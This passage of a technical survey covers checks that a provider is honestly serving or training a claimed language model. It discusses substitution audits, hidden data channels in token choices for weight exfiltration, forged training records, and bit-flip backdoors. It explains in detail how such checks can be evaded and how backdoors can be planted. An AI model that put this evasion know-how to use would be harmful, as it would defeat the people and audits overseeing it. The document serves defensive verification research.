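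| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, developer's service | 11% / 0% | 42% / 0% | 78% / 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller sibling (Qwen3.8-Flash) | 29% / 69% | 83% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Another family (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 76% / 94% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Mixture-of-experts sibling (Gemma-4-26B-A4B) | 29% / 95% | 89% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The thresholds explain much of this. When 5 percent of answers are replaced, a batch of 200 contains about ten substitutes. If the threshold is 8, nearly all ten must look odd to trigger an alarm, unless some honest answers also look odd. Longer answers help because they contain more evidence. With 10 percent replaced, doubling the batch to 400 requests raised detection of the outside provider's copy from 33 to 62 percent for short answers and from 69 to 93 percent for long ones.

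The main exception is the developer's own service, where the auditor detected the substitute on long answers at most 7 percent of the time, whatever the share replaced or the number of requests. The substitute is the same release as in the row above, so the difference must come from how the two services ran the model. The developer's service may produce less varied text, to which the claimed model assigns high probability. The auditor counts only answers that are less probable than expected, so it would miss such text. If so, a provider who adjusted a substitute's settings for this purpose might escape detection, as happened with the cross-entropy check. Mei and colleagues used substitutes as commercial services ran them, so their results do not show whether this would work.

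The check also deliberately ignores quantization. Mei and colleagues counted 8-bit and 4-bit copies as legitimate configurations, and commercial services that run 4-bit versions passed almost every audit of short answers. When they calibrated two earlier text-only tests on the same broad range, neither detected any 10 percent substitutions with 200 requests. One of them, the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, had performed well against both quantization and full substitution in its own evaluation. Accepting more kinds of honest service widened the tolerance band, as pooling different chips did for Token-DiFR.

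False alarms were rare for most of the 26 ordinary services that Mei and colleagues took to be honest, but one service failed 6.9 percent of its audits. Auditing that service weekly would raise a false alarm about once every 14 weeks, so a single alarm is reason to audit again rather than to accuse the provider.

Neither Guo and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues tested a model distilled to pass as the claimed model, meaning trained to imitate its answers. Such a model should be harder to detect than an ordinary sibling with any check that uses only text, because distillation raises the probability that the claimed model assigns to the distilled model's output. It would have a harder time with a seeded token check, which requires the same token rather than a plausible one, and with an activation fingerprint, which it could pass only if the real model were run as well.

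## Experiments on rare outputs and on data hidden in token choices

A verifier can add up the small traces that a cheaper model leaves across thousands of answers, but there is almost nothing to add up if the provider runs the real model and changes one answer in a million. To catch that change, the verifier has to replay the altered answer and then distinguish the alteration from ordinary rounding differences, and the tolerance affects only the second step.

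### How many answers to replay

If one answer in a million is false, 10,000 random replays have about a 1 percent chance of including a false answer, by the sampling formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the fraction of answers that are false and k is the number of replays. A 95 percent chance requires about three million replays.

Some verifiers could afford three million replays. At 500 tokens per answer, that is 1.5 billion tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. False alarms are the harder problem. Only about three of the three million answers would be altered, while a check with a false positive rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag about 30,000 honest ones. Reducing the rate to one in a million would leave about three false alarms.

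A verifier may also need several altered answers before it can be sure. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculate that if 1 percent of answers are altered, 460 replays give a 99 percent chance of drawing at least one altered answer, and 12,460 give the same chance of drawing at least 100. If one answer in a million is altered, both figures are about 10,000 times larger.

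The calculation assumes that the provider cannot predict which answers the verifier will replay. Even then, a provider that cheats once escapes detection with a probability equal to the share of answers the verifier does not replay. If one false answer could do serious harm, the safest course is to replay every answer before acting on it. Because replay runs three to five times faster than generation, this adds between a fifth and a third to the computation required. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the provider holds answers until the verifier approves them and regenerates any that fail.

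### How averages and caps hide a single deviation

Token-DiFR scores each token by how far it falls short of the token that the shared seed requires. Suppose that in a typical honest answer of 1,000 tokens, ten tokens score 0.1 and the rest score 0. The total is about 1, and it varies by about 0.3 from one answer to the next. If the provider changes one token and it scores 5, the total rises to about 6, which is easy to spot. But if the verifier adds up the scores of 1,000 answers, the honest total is about 1,000 and varies by about 10, so an extra 5 is too small to detect.

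Capping the scores makes this worse. With a cap of 0.2, about where Karvonen and colleagues usually set it for Qwen3-8B, the altered token adds 0.2 to the total instead of 5. An increase of 0.2 is within the normal variation of even a single answer.

An alarm that reacts to any single extreme token has the opposite problem. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of that model, about one token in 2,000 fell outside the verifier's shortlist and so received the maximum score. At that rate, the alarm would go off for about a fifth of honest 500-token answers.

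### A simulated sampling fault

Karvonen and colleagues tested a rare deviation by simulating a fault in the serving software. For 1 percent of tokens, the software ignored the model's logits and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32 tokens. It sampled all other tokens normally.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score detected both versions of the fault after a modest number of tokens, even when the honest runs came from several hardware setups. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score detected the top-2 fault only when the provider and verifier used the same chip and software. When the honest runs were pooled, it also detected the top-32 fault less well than cross-entropy did.

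The scores show why the average failed.

| Run | Average score, leaving out infinite scores | Level that one token in 1,000 exceeds | Tokens outside the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all honest setups | under 0.01 | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top-2 fault | 0.01 | 2.45 | 0.28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top-32 fault | under 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest, same setup as verifier | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
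| Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest, one A100 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, top-2 fault | under 0.01 | 1.86 | 0.31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, top-32 fault | under 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.94% |

The honest A100 run of Qwen3-30B-A3B had a higher average score than either faulty run. The last column shows the fault most clearly. The shortlist holds only the most likely tokens that make up 95 percent of the probability, so when one token has nearly all the probability, it is the only one on the shortlist. A random pick from the top 32 then almost always falls outside it. These picks are the strongest evidence of the fault, but capping gives them the same score as an unlucky token from an honest run.

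Karvonen and colleagues restored detection by setting scores to zero if they fell below the level that one honest token in 10,000 exceeds, then averaging the result. With 10,000 tokens, this separated the top-2 fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest runs with an AUC of 1 at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The paper gives two values for the cap in this test, but with either one the method mostly counts tokens outside the shortlist. A faulty run of 10,000 tokens would contain about 31 of these, and an honest run at most about 12. Raising the cap on the ordinary average to the level that only one honest token in 100,000 exceeds also helped with rare faults, but it made quantization harder to detect.

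A fault in 1 percent of tokens affects about five tokens in every 500, so it is much more common than one altered answer in a million. If the fault were 100 times rarer, the excess of tokens outside the shortlist would be 100 times smaller. Noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample, so the verifier would need 10,000 times as many tokens to detect it. Even that would not be enough if the verifier didn't know which honest setup to expect, because the excess would be about 0.002 percent of tokens, while honest setups for this model differ from each other by 0.1 percent.

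### Token choices as a hidden channel

When the check would accept more than one token, the provider can send a message through its choice of token. Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who has taken over a company's model server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights in ordinary answers. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers. The hijacked server is the dishonest provider, and the verifier is an isolated server that the company still controls.

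The capacity of a position, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable tokens. A position with one acceptable token carries no information, while a position with two carries one bit, because the attacker can pick one token to mean 0 and the other to mean 1.

Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much data an attacker can hide, whatever encoding the attacker uses. For a given prompt and seed, honest hardware nearly always produces the same answer, but rounding gives a few alternatives a small probability. The verifier chooses a threshold of r bits per token and rejects an answer of ℓ tokens if its probability is below 2^(−rℓ). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(rℓ) answers can pass. The attacker's choice among them conveys at most rℓ bits, or r bits per token. With r = 0.02 and 500 tokens, at most 1,024 answers pass, so the attacker can send at most 10 bits. Lowering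 r reduces how much data the attacker can send, but the verifier then rejects more honest answers.

The limit holds even if the accomplice knows the seed and the exact probabilities, but it depends on several conditions:

- The verifier is not compromised, and it has a correct record of every prompt, answer and seed.
- The attacker does not know which answers the verifier will replay.
- The attacker has no other way to send data, such as varying the response time.
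- The attacker cannot influence the seeds.

Without the last condition, the attacker could try different seeds until an honest run produced text that carried the message. That text would pass even a bit-for-bit replay. The theorem also assumes that the verifier knows the true probability of each answer, but in practice it has to estimate that probability from a model of rounding noise.

The limit on hidden data is lower if the attacker learns the random numbers only as it generates each token. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2 percent of tokens had more than one acceptable choice, which they approximate as two choices each time. If the attacker also has limited time to search, the limit is barely above 0.02 bits per token. This assumes that the positions with more than one choice are independent, and the researchers warn that an attacker might find prompts that produce more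 of them. They present another theorem as a stricter limit, but its printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same values, so the formula probably contains an error.

### The measured limit

To measure how much data token choices could hide, Rinberg and colleagues ran four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 chat prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. They scored each token separately and counted how many alternatives would have passed. About 0.1 percent of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the worst possible score, so the researchers also checked each token's rank in the raw logits. They classed a poorly scoring token as suspicious if it ranked near the top, for example among the first 8, and assumed it could carry 3 bits. They classed poorly scoring tokens below that rank as dangerous.

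For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limited hidden data to under 0.5 percent of the information in the traffic, which slows an attacker more than 200-fold. At a terabyte of traffic per day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The paper gives the false positive rate as below 10⁻² (1 percent) in the abstract but as 10⁻² percent (one in 10,000) in the list of contributions. Its charts show the rate in percent, which favours the smaller figure. The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. At one in 10,000, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain a token flagged as dangerous, and at 1 percent almost all of them would.

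The factor of 200 seems to be measured against an attacker who can send any token at all, at about 16 bits each, so 0.5 percent is about 0.08 bits per token. A simple filter would catch such text because it would be gibberish. Ordinary text has much less room for hidden data. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of the same model, the average cross-entropy was 0.27 nats, or about 0.4 bits per token. An attacker who had to imitate normal chat answers could send little more than that even without a seed check, so the check slows this attacker only about fivefold. The check helps more when the accomplice asks for unpredictable text, such as lists of random numbers, because the seed still leaves only a few acceptable tokens at each position.

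### Small secrets

Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine the scores of many tokens into an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) shows that this choice matters. The paper tests the simplest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers the alarm went off on at least 98 percent of honest streams, and it missed every attack by an attacker who did not know the seed.

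The paper's own monitor keeps a running score, like the stake of a gambler betting that the server is dishonest. The score starts at 1 and changes after each answer. It grows when mismatched tokens appear more often than in honest runs, especially where the seed's preferred token was well ahead of the runner-up, and shrinks otherwise. If the server is honest, the score is not expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing for calibration errors, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. This bound holds only if the server was honest during calibration and the mix of prompts stays the same.

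The monitor caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. These attackers hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. An attacker who knows the seed can limit changes to tokens that were nearly tied, where honest mismatches also occur. For Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every such attack at 0.026 bits per token, but only 6 percent at 0.010. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest mismatches are more common, it caught none at 0.030 bits per token, the highest rate tested. The researchers drew all the test streams for each setting from a single pool of 250 answers, so results may differ in other deployments.

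At 0.03 bits per token, copying a one-terabyte model would take years. But the 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, enough to hide about 2,100 bits, or sixteen 128-bit encryption keys. The accomplice in this experiment needed log-probabilities to decode the message, so a company can make this harder by withholding them from customers, though a slower code that uses only the text might still work.

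### One wrong answer

The limit on bits restricts how many different answers the provider can choose from, regardless of what they mean. A loan decision is a single bit, so if a model is almost evenly split between "approve" and "reject", the provider can pick either one without exceeding the limit.

Replay makes this easier because the verifier feeds in the provider's own text and scores each token given the ones before it. Suppose the honest answer begins "The applicant is eligible", and after "is" the word "not" scored almost as high as "eligible". If the provider picks "not", it can generate the rest of the answer honestly from the changed opening. The replay then finds one small mismatch, even though the conclusion is the opposite.

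Replaying the answer would reveal the change if the decisive token was not close to a tie, but the verifier might not replay that answer. Replay does not help against a backdoor in the committed weights.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the serving software break near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, similar to the one Yao and colleagues propose. This would remove most of the provider's choice, but some would remain near the cutoff for a near-tie, where ordinary rounding differences can determine whether the rule applies.

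## Experiments on tolerance in replayed training

Replaying a model's answers cannot reveal a change that the provider made to the weights before committing to them. A customer who pays a provider to train a model, or to fine-tune one (continue its training on new data), therefore needs to check the training itself. Training can also be replayed, but each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small rounding differences grow.

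### How a verifier replays training

Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the computer calculates the gradient (how the model's error on a batch of examples would change with each weight) and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. A setting called the learning rate controls how far they move.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that later systems adapt. The provider saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every k steps and records which examples went into each batch, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps, and measures the distance between its weights and the provider's next checkpoint. It accepts the segment if the distance is at most a threshold δ.

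The verifier has to work in segments because it cannot reproduce a whole run. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights, batches and settings. The distance between the two final models was about 95 percent of the distance between two independently trained models. When they replayed one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.1 percent of the distance between independently trained models. With only deterministic operations, the full-run error was still 57 percent of that distance, and accuracy fell by more than a percentage point.

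The threshold must be larger than the numerical noise that honest training produces in one segment, but much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Shorter segments allow a tighter threshold, but the provider has to store more checkpoints.

To save work, the verifier replays only the few segments in each epoch (one pass through the training data) where the weights moved furthest. Jia and colleagues had in mind a fraud in which someone steals a finished model, trains a new one briefly, and joins the two records to claim the stolen model as their own work. The false record has one large jump among thousands of genuine updates. In their tests the jump was about as long as the distance between two unrelated models, so replaying the single largest update per epoch always found it. Replaying the same number of randomly chosen updates would have found it about once in 390 attempts.

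### How false records passed

Jia and colleagues conjectured, without proving it, that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training the model. In experiments supporting this, they tried to run training backwards from the finished weights. The reconstructed steps replayed less accurately than steps from real training, and the resulting starting weights did not look randomly initialized.

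Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged training records that passed the check. They assumed, as Jia and colleagues had, that the forger knows the finished weights and can modify the training data. For ResNet-20, records of 1,000 to 6,000 steps passed and took less time to make than the honest run of 78,000 steps. The method also worked on a harder image task and on a small part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

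The weakness comes from comparing the replay error with a fixed distance. Let g be the move the record claims for a segment and g′ the move the verifier gets by replaying it. The check accepts if |g − g′| ≤ δ. Since |g − g′| is at most |g| + |g′|, the segment passes whenever both moves are shorter than δ/2, even if they point in opposite directions. A record made of tiny moves can therefore pass without containing any real training. Honest replays differ, so the threshold must be above zero, and small enough moves will still pass however low it is set.

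Tightening the threshold does not solve this. In most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the false records replayed more accurately than the honest ones, so a stricter threshold would have rejected honest providers first.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the 2021 forgery was more fragile than it seemed. All seven researchers who proposed the original method took part in this work. On the harder image task, the forgery had relied on segments of 100 steps and a threshold of 10 percent of the distance between unrelated models. It failed with segments of 10 steps and a threshold of 1 percent, and the verifier, not the forger, should choose these settings. But Fang and colleagues then built a new forgery that exploited the same weakness and required almost no computation. It passed with a threshold of 0.8 percent even though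 the verifier replayed every segment.

They also defeated verifiers that check the largest updates first. A forger who knows that the verifier replays five segments per epoch can include five large, genuine updates and fabricate the rest. In their tests, the verifier always picked the genuine updates. Jia and colleagues had noted this possibility and suggested adding some random checks.

Fang and colleagues' forged records were invalid, so a strict enough check on every step would have rejected them. Fang and colleagues tried and failed to construct a fully valid record with little computation, but whether someone who holds the finished weights could do so remains an open question.

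### Later designs

Zhang and colleagues suggested using looser thresholds early in training, when the noise in honest runs is larger, and tighter ones later. They acknowledged that a forger could adapt by making the later moves smaller. They also considered a cryptographic proof of the whole run, but it would need an overwhelming amount of computation.

Fang and colleagues proposed scaling the threshold to the size of the update. The verifier accepts a segment only if

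|g − g′| < α × min(|g|, |g′|),

where α is a constant. Shrinking the moves no longer helps, because the allowance shrinks with them. The rule also limits the difference in direction. With α = 1, the difference is the shortest side of the triangle formed by g, g′ and g − g′, so the angle between the two moves must be under 60 degrees. With α = 0.1, it must be under about 6 degrees. Setting α to 1 was enough to reject every forgery known at the time, but a 60-degree allowance is wide, and Fang and colleagues could not show that a cleverer forger would fail.

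Another approach relies on incentives. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes that the provider cares only about its payoff. It also makes the random seed for training depend on the provider's identity, so the seed in a stolen training record does not match the thief's identity.

A customer who orders a fine-tuning job can fix the dataset, the order of the batches and the learning rate before training starts. A provider bound to these choices cannot use steps that barely move the weights. The 2021 verifier lacked this advantage because the forgers could choose their own data and settings.

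In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) fix all of this publicly before training begins. Their verifier replays a segment, then calculates two gradients on the same batch, one at its own final weights and one at the provider's. It compares the two gradients using percentile limits like TAO's instead of a single distance. They prefer comparing gradients to comparing weights because some steps in the weight update, such as capping large gradients, can shrink the trace that cheating leaves in the weights.

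Percentile limits help because a single distance can miss changes concentrated in a few values. Suppose honest noise changes each of a million values by 0.001. The total length of the difference is 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. Changing one value by 1 gives a difference of the same length but moves that value 1,000 times as far as the noise does. A limit on the largest difference catches this change, which a limit on total length would miss.

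Su and colleagues set their limits using ten types of GPU and a safety factor of three. They then tested the check against a provider who knew the limits and tried to steer chosen predictions without exceeding them. No attack succeeded, even with segments of 2,000 steps. The same attack got past the 2021 weight-distance check when the verifier replayed single steps.

The designers ran these tests themselves and did not include attacks on the optimizer state, the running averages that many training methods keep alongside the weights. The tolerance limits also need to suit the training job. Limits calibrated on a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1 percent of honest segments on a general one. If a verifier replayed 20 such segments and failed the provider for a single rejection, it would fail about one honest provider in five.

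### AFTUNE's tests of poisoned weights

AFTUNE, which replays small blocks of a model inside a protected processor, also covers fine-tuning. A training block spans a few layers and a few consecutive steps. The provider commits to the weights at the start and end of each block and to the activations and gradients at its borders. The verifier then recomputes them.

The AFTUNE researchers measured the honest error in the recomputed weights as a relative L2 distance, using BF16. The error grew with the number of layers in a block, as it did for activations, and with the number of steps, but it stayed small in every configuration.

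*Trusting What You Cannot See* then describes two searches for the smallest harmful change to the weights. One planted a backdoor while trying to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, and the other forced wrong answers on chosen inputs. Both could alter every weight. The paper reports that the changes that worked were orders of magnitude larger than the honest error. It also tests two published methods of planting a backdoor by editing weights, which changed four layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Replaying the affected blocks showed large deviations for both methods.

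This result is better for the verifier than the one for activations, where BF16 noise was often large enough to hide an effective deviation. This is probably because a training replay starts from the provider's saved weights, so most of the numbers are already identical and rounding affects only the small updates the block adds.

The honest error should therefore also be compared with the size of a block's normal weight update, as the earlier forgeries showed. If the threshold on the weights were larger than that update, a provider could leave the weights unchanged and still pass that part of the check. AFTUNE also compares activations and gradients, which makes this less attractive, because a provider who has to supply them correctly has already done most of the work of training.

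The smallest change the researchers found was enough for the attack to succeed, but a smaller one might also work, so the true minimum is at or below the reported figure. They call the figure a lower bound because they attacked one example at a time, and a real attacker would usually want to affect many.

A provider could also spread a change over many blocks, because each block has its own allowance, as each layer does when the verifier replays layers separately. A job of 8,000 steps with eight steps per block has 1,000 blocks. If the provider pushed the weights in the same direction by the full allowance in every block, and later training did not undo the effect, the total change could reach 1,000 times what a single block permits. That could close a gap of three orders of magnitude, and replaying more blocks would not reveal it, because every block would pass. The AFTUNE tests do not address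 this, because they compared one change with the error of one block. The closest test is Su and colleagues' attack within their gradient limits, and that attack failed.

### Why small edits are harder to catch than skipped training

Most verifiers will replay only some of the blocks. The sampling formula for replayed answers applies here with the roles of its two numbers exchanged. If the verifier checks a share p of the blocks and the provider has altered k of them, the chance of checking at least one altered block is about

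1 − (1 − p)^k.

AFTUNE analyzes a published backdoor attack that used 1,401 poisoned training examples. With 16 examples per step and four steps per block, each block covers 64 examples, so the poisoned ones are spread over at least 22 blocks. A verifier who checks 10 percent of the blocks where training data enter the model has a 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 percent, chance of checking an affected one. If the provider has altered only one block, the chance is 10 percent, and the verifier would have to check 90 percent of these blocks to raise it to 90 percent.

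The table gives the detection rates that the AFTUNE researchers calculated for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples. Each block covers four layers and eight steps, for a total of 128 blocks. The verifier picks blocks at random from the whole run.

| What the provider does | Blocks affected | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the steps | 64 | 5% | 99.3% |
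| Skips a quarter of the steps | 32 | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 2 | 20% | 35.9% |
| Alters 20% of the weights at one step | 2 | 30% | 51.4% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 1 | 50% | 50.0% |

A provider that skips training steps saves money only if it skips many of them, and each skipped step affects every layer. Tampering with the weights, by contrast, can succeed in a single training block. The provider then trains honestly from the altered weights, so every later block replays correctly and the change stays in the model unless further training removes it.

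The chances in the table are upper limits because they assume that replaying an altered block always exposes the change, so a tighter threshold cannot raise them. The number of altered weights also matters little, since changing a single weight affects one block, just as changing 10 percent of them does. A single-weight change may also fall below the threshold even if the verifier replays that block. Other experiments address how small an edit can be and still change a model's behaviour.

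Smaller blocks make detection more likely. With two layers per block instead of four, the same changes affect twice as many blocks, and the chance of detection rises from 51.4 to 76.3 percent for the 20 percent edit and from 50.0 to 74.9 percent for the 10 percent edit. But the provider then has more data to hash and store. Halving both the layers and the steps per block raised the extra training time for this model from 21 to 36 percent.

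A verifier can detect poisoning more often by checking only the first layers, where poisoned examples have to enter. If it uses 10 percent of the total checking effort on those blocks, it can cover about 13 of the 16 and detect the poisoning in the table 97.8 percent of the time. The same approach doesn't work for weight edits, because they can be in any layer at any step.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compared the formula with measurements. They trained small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, fabricated part of each record, and replayed ten segments of 50 steps. They divided the replay error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, so a segment the provider never computed has an error of 1, however small the claimed move.

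| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

Nearly all the false records that passed were accepted because none of the ten segments the verifier replayed came from the fabricated part. In one of the 22 cases that Nguyen and colleagues traced, the cause was the tolerance. The provider had computed the first 35 steps of a replayed segment and made up the other 15, and the segment's error of 0.58 was below that network's threshold of 0.65. They set each threshold at ten times the largest honest error. For the image classifier, whose calculations vary most between runs, the thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. A verifier with a threshold of 0.84 accepts a segment even if most of its movement is wrong.

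Nguyen and colleagues estimated a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of detecting a provider who tampers with a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor. They did not test forgers who design their records to survive replay.

All of these figures depend on the provider not knowing which blocks the verifier will replay. If the verifier announces its choices during training, the provider can wait until the last chosen block has passed and then cheat freely. Even without an announcement, a provider that sees when the protected processor is running can learn something about the verifier's habits. The AFTUNE paper therefore recommends that customers choose blocks only after the provider has committed to the whole run.

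## Experiments that change a few weights or bits

A verifier that checks training by replaying it can miss a change to a single weight if it never replays the block that contains the change. Several groups have measured the effect of such small changes on finished models, and in some experiments flipping one bit was enough to plant a backdoor. The effect depends heavily on which bit is flipped.

### How much one bit matters

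An FP32 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The mantissa gives a value of at least 1 and less than 2, and the exponent sets the power of two that multiplies it. For example, 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹ and 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹.

In FP32, flipping the last mantissa bit of 0.5 changes it by 2⁻²⁴, or 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is as small as ordinary rounding error. Flipping the lowest exponent bit of 0.75 raises the exponent from −1 to 0 and doubles the number to 1.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10³⁸, close to the largest number FP32 can hold. BF16 has only seven mantissa bits but the same eight exponent bits, so flipping an exponent bit changes a number as much as it does in FP32.

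*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits. Flipping one mantissa bit of the weight −0.1094 changes it to about −0.117, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to −7,168.

INT8 stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a shared scale factor. A bit flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps, half of that range, so it cannot make the weight enormous. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) says that attacks on INT8 models therefore typically need more flips. In its tests on three language models, however, the INT8 copies needed 13, 4 and 7 flips, and the BF16 copies needed 14, 3 and 7.

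An attacker who wants to plant a hidden backdoor has to avoid bit flips that change a weight too much or too little. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping the highest exponent bit makes the whole model malfunction, while flipping a mantissa bit changes the weight too little to plant a backdoor.

### Why an average hides one altered weight

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights with a typical size of 0.01. The L2 norm of the weights is then 0.01 × √8,000,000,000, or about 894. Changing one weight from 0.75 to 1.5 gives a relative L2 distance of 0.75/894, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴. Changing every weight by a little less than a thousandth of the typical size would give the same distance.

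Rounding the same weights from FP32 to BF16 moves them by a relative L2 distance of about 1.5 × 10⁻³, nearly twice as far as the flip does. A verifier who measured the distance over the whole model and allowed for this rounding would probably accept the flipped weight.

Measuring each layer separately makes the flip easier to detect. In one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights of the same typical size, the length is only 41, so the flip produces a distance of 1.8 percent. Limiting how much each weight can change works even better, because rounding to BF16 moves a weight by at most about 0.4 percent of its value, while the flip moves it by 100 percent.

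These distances matter mainly in replayed training, where the verifier recomputes the weights. When a provider is only running a model, a hash is enough to check the weights, even if the provider rounds them to BF16. That rounding gives the same result every time, so the verifier can round its own copy before hashing it.

### One-bit backdoors in image classifiers

Li and colleagues planted backdoors in FP32 image classifiers by flipping one bit, a method they call OneFlip. The flip enlarges one weight, and a faint pattern added to an image then activates that weight strongly enough to decide the answer. The attack succeeded 99.6 percent of the time on average across four image datasets and several kinds of network. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 0.06 percent, roughly one extra mistake in 1,700 images, which a routine accuracy test would miss. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural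 Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports similar results for quantized classifiers, with 98.9 percent success and no average loss of accuracy.

These results assume that the attacker flips only the chosen bit. A provider can do that by writing the new value directly. An outsider has to rely on Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which heavy use of some memory cells flips bits in neighbouring ones. The cells that flip differ from chip to chip, and unwanted flips usually accompany the intended one.

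*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the OneFlip attack on three ordinary DDR4 memory chips. Against ResNet-20, a small network, the attack worked well on the chip with the fewest weak cells. On the other two chips, its success rate fell to 83 and 67 percent, and the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 78 and 64 percent. For the larger VGG-16, accuracy on the three chips was 75, 53 and 67 percent. Undamaged copies of these networks are more than 90 percent accurate, so a basic accuracy test would reveal the drop.

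Roy and colleagues then designed a backdoor around all the bits that a particular chip would flip. This took many more flips, 70 to 434 in the INT8 versions of the two networks, but the success rate stayed close to 90 percent on every chip. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) used the same design on a desktop computer whose main processor and graphics unit share memory.

| Model | Format | Bits flipped | Attack success rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
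|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | INT8 | 70 | 89.7% | 90.5% | 82.8% |
| VGG-16 | INT8 | 319 | 90.1% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-50 | INT8 | 1,513 | 84.4% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-20 | FP32 | 359 | 90.0% | 91.3% | 85.0% |
| VGG-16 | FP32 | 496 | 90.2% | 93.3% | 85.9% |
| ResNet-50 | FP32 | 1,701 | 88.7% | 96.1% | 85.1% |

Even the 1,701 flips in the last row change only about two bits in every million. The accuracy loss is easier to detect. It averages six percentage points and is 11 for the FP32 version of ResNet-50, which a few hundred labelled images would be enough to reveal.

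The success rates also overstate the effect of the flips. The trigger in *ROBBIN* is a patch covering about a tenth of the image, and it fooled even the undamaged ResNet-20 in 49 percent of cases in FP32 and 62 percent in INT8. The flips therefore account for only part of the 90 percent success rate.

### A few flipped bits in a language model

The attack in *SBFA* (2025) cut a language model's accuracy to near zero by flipping a single bit. In *BitHydra* (2025), flipping one to four bits made models keep writing until they reached the length limit on more than 90 percent of prompts. Customers would soon notice either fault.

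Guo and colleagues tried to change particular answers while leaving the rest of the model intact. They planted wrong answers to two questions, which asked for the first president of the United States and the world's highest mountain. This took 3 to 14 bit flips in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B in BF16, with scores out of 100 on tests of reading, mathematics and factual knowledge.

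| Planted answer | Bits flipped | Reading | Mathematics | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another US president | 1 | 75 | 84 | 49 |
| An unrelated Japanese name | 8 | 69 | 68 | 33 |
| Another real mountain | 3 | 78 | 83 | 62 |
| An unrelated mountain name | 14 | 59 | 61 | 36 |
| Both plausible answers | 4 | 76 | 81 | 48 |
| Both unrelated answers | 32 | 52 | 60 | 32 |

The logit margin explains much of the difference. When Llama-3.1-8B is about to name the first president, "George" has a logit of 26.4 and "John" (for John Adams) has 17.4, a gap of 9. The gap between "George" and the first token of the Japanese name is 16. Closing a larger gap takes more flips, and each flip does some damage to the model's other behavior.

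That damage is larger than the paper's description of "minor degradation" suggests. The main comparison is with other attacks, not with the original models, so the exact loss is unclear. But the INT8 copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored only 36 on factual questions after the TFL flips, while a copy that Guo and colleagues altered with PrisonBreak scored 61. The evidence on targeted answers also comes from only two questions.

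In the main experiments, all the flips were in the matrix that turns the final activations into logits. An activation fingerprint such as TOPLOC's covers only the values that enter this matrix, so the flips would not change the fingerprint. The verifier would also have to compare logits or seeded tokens, and would see a wrong answer only if it replayed a request that produces one.

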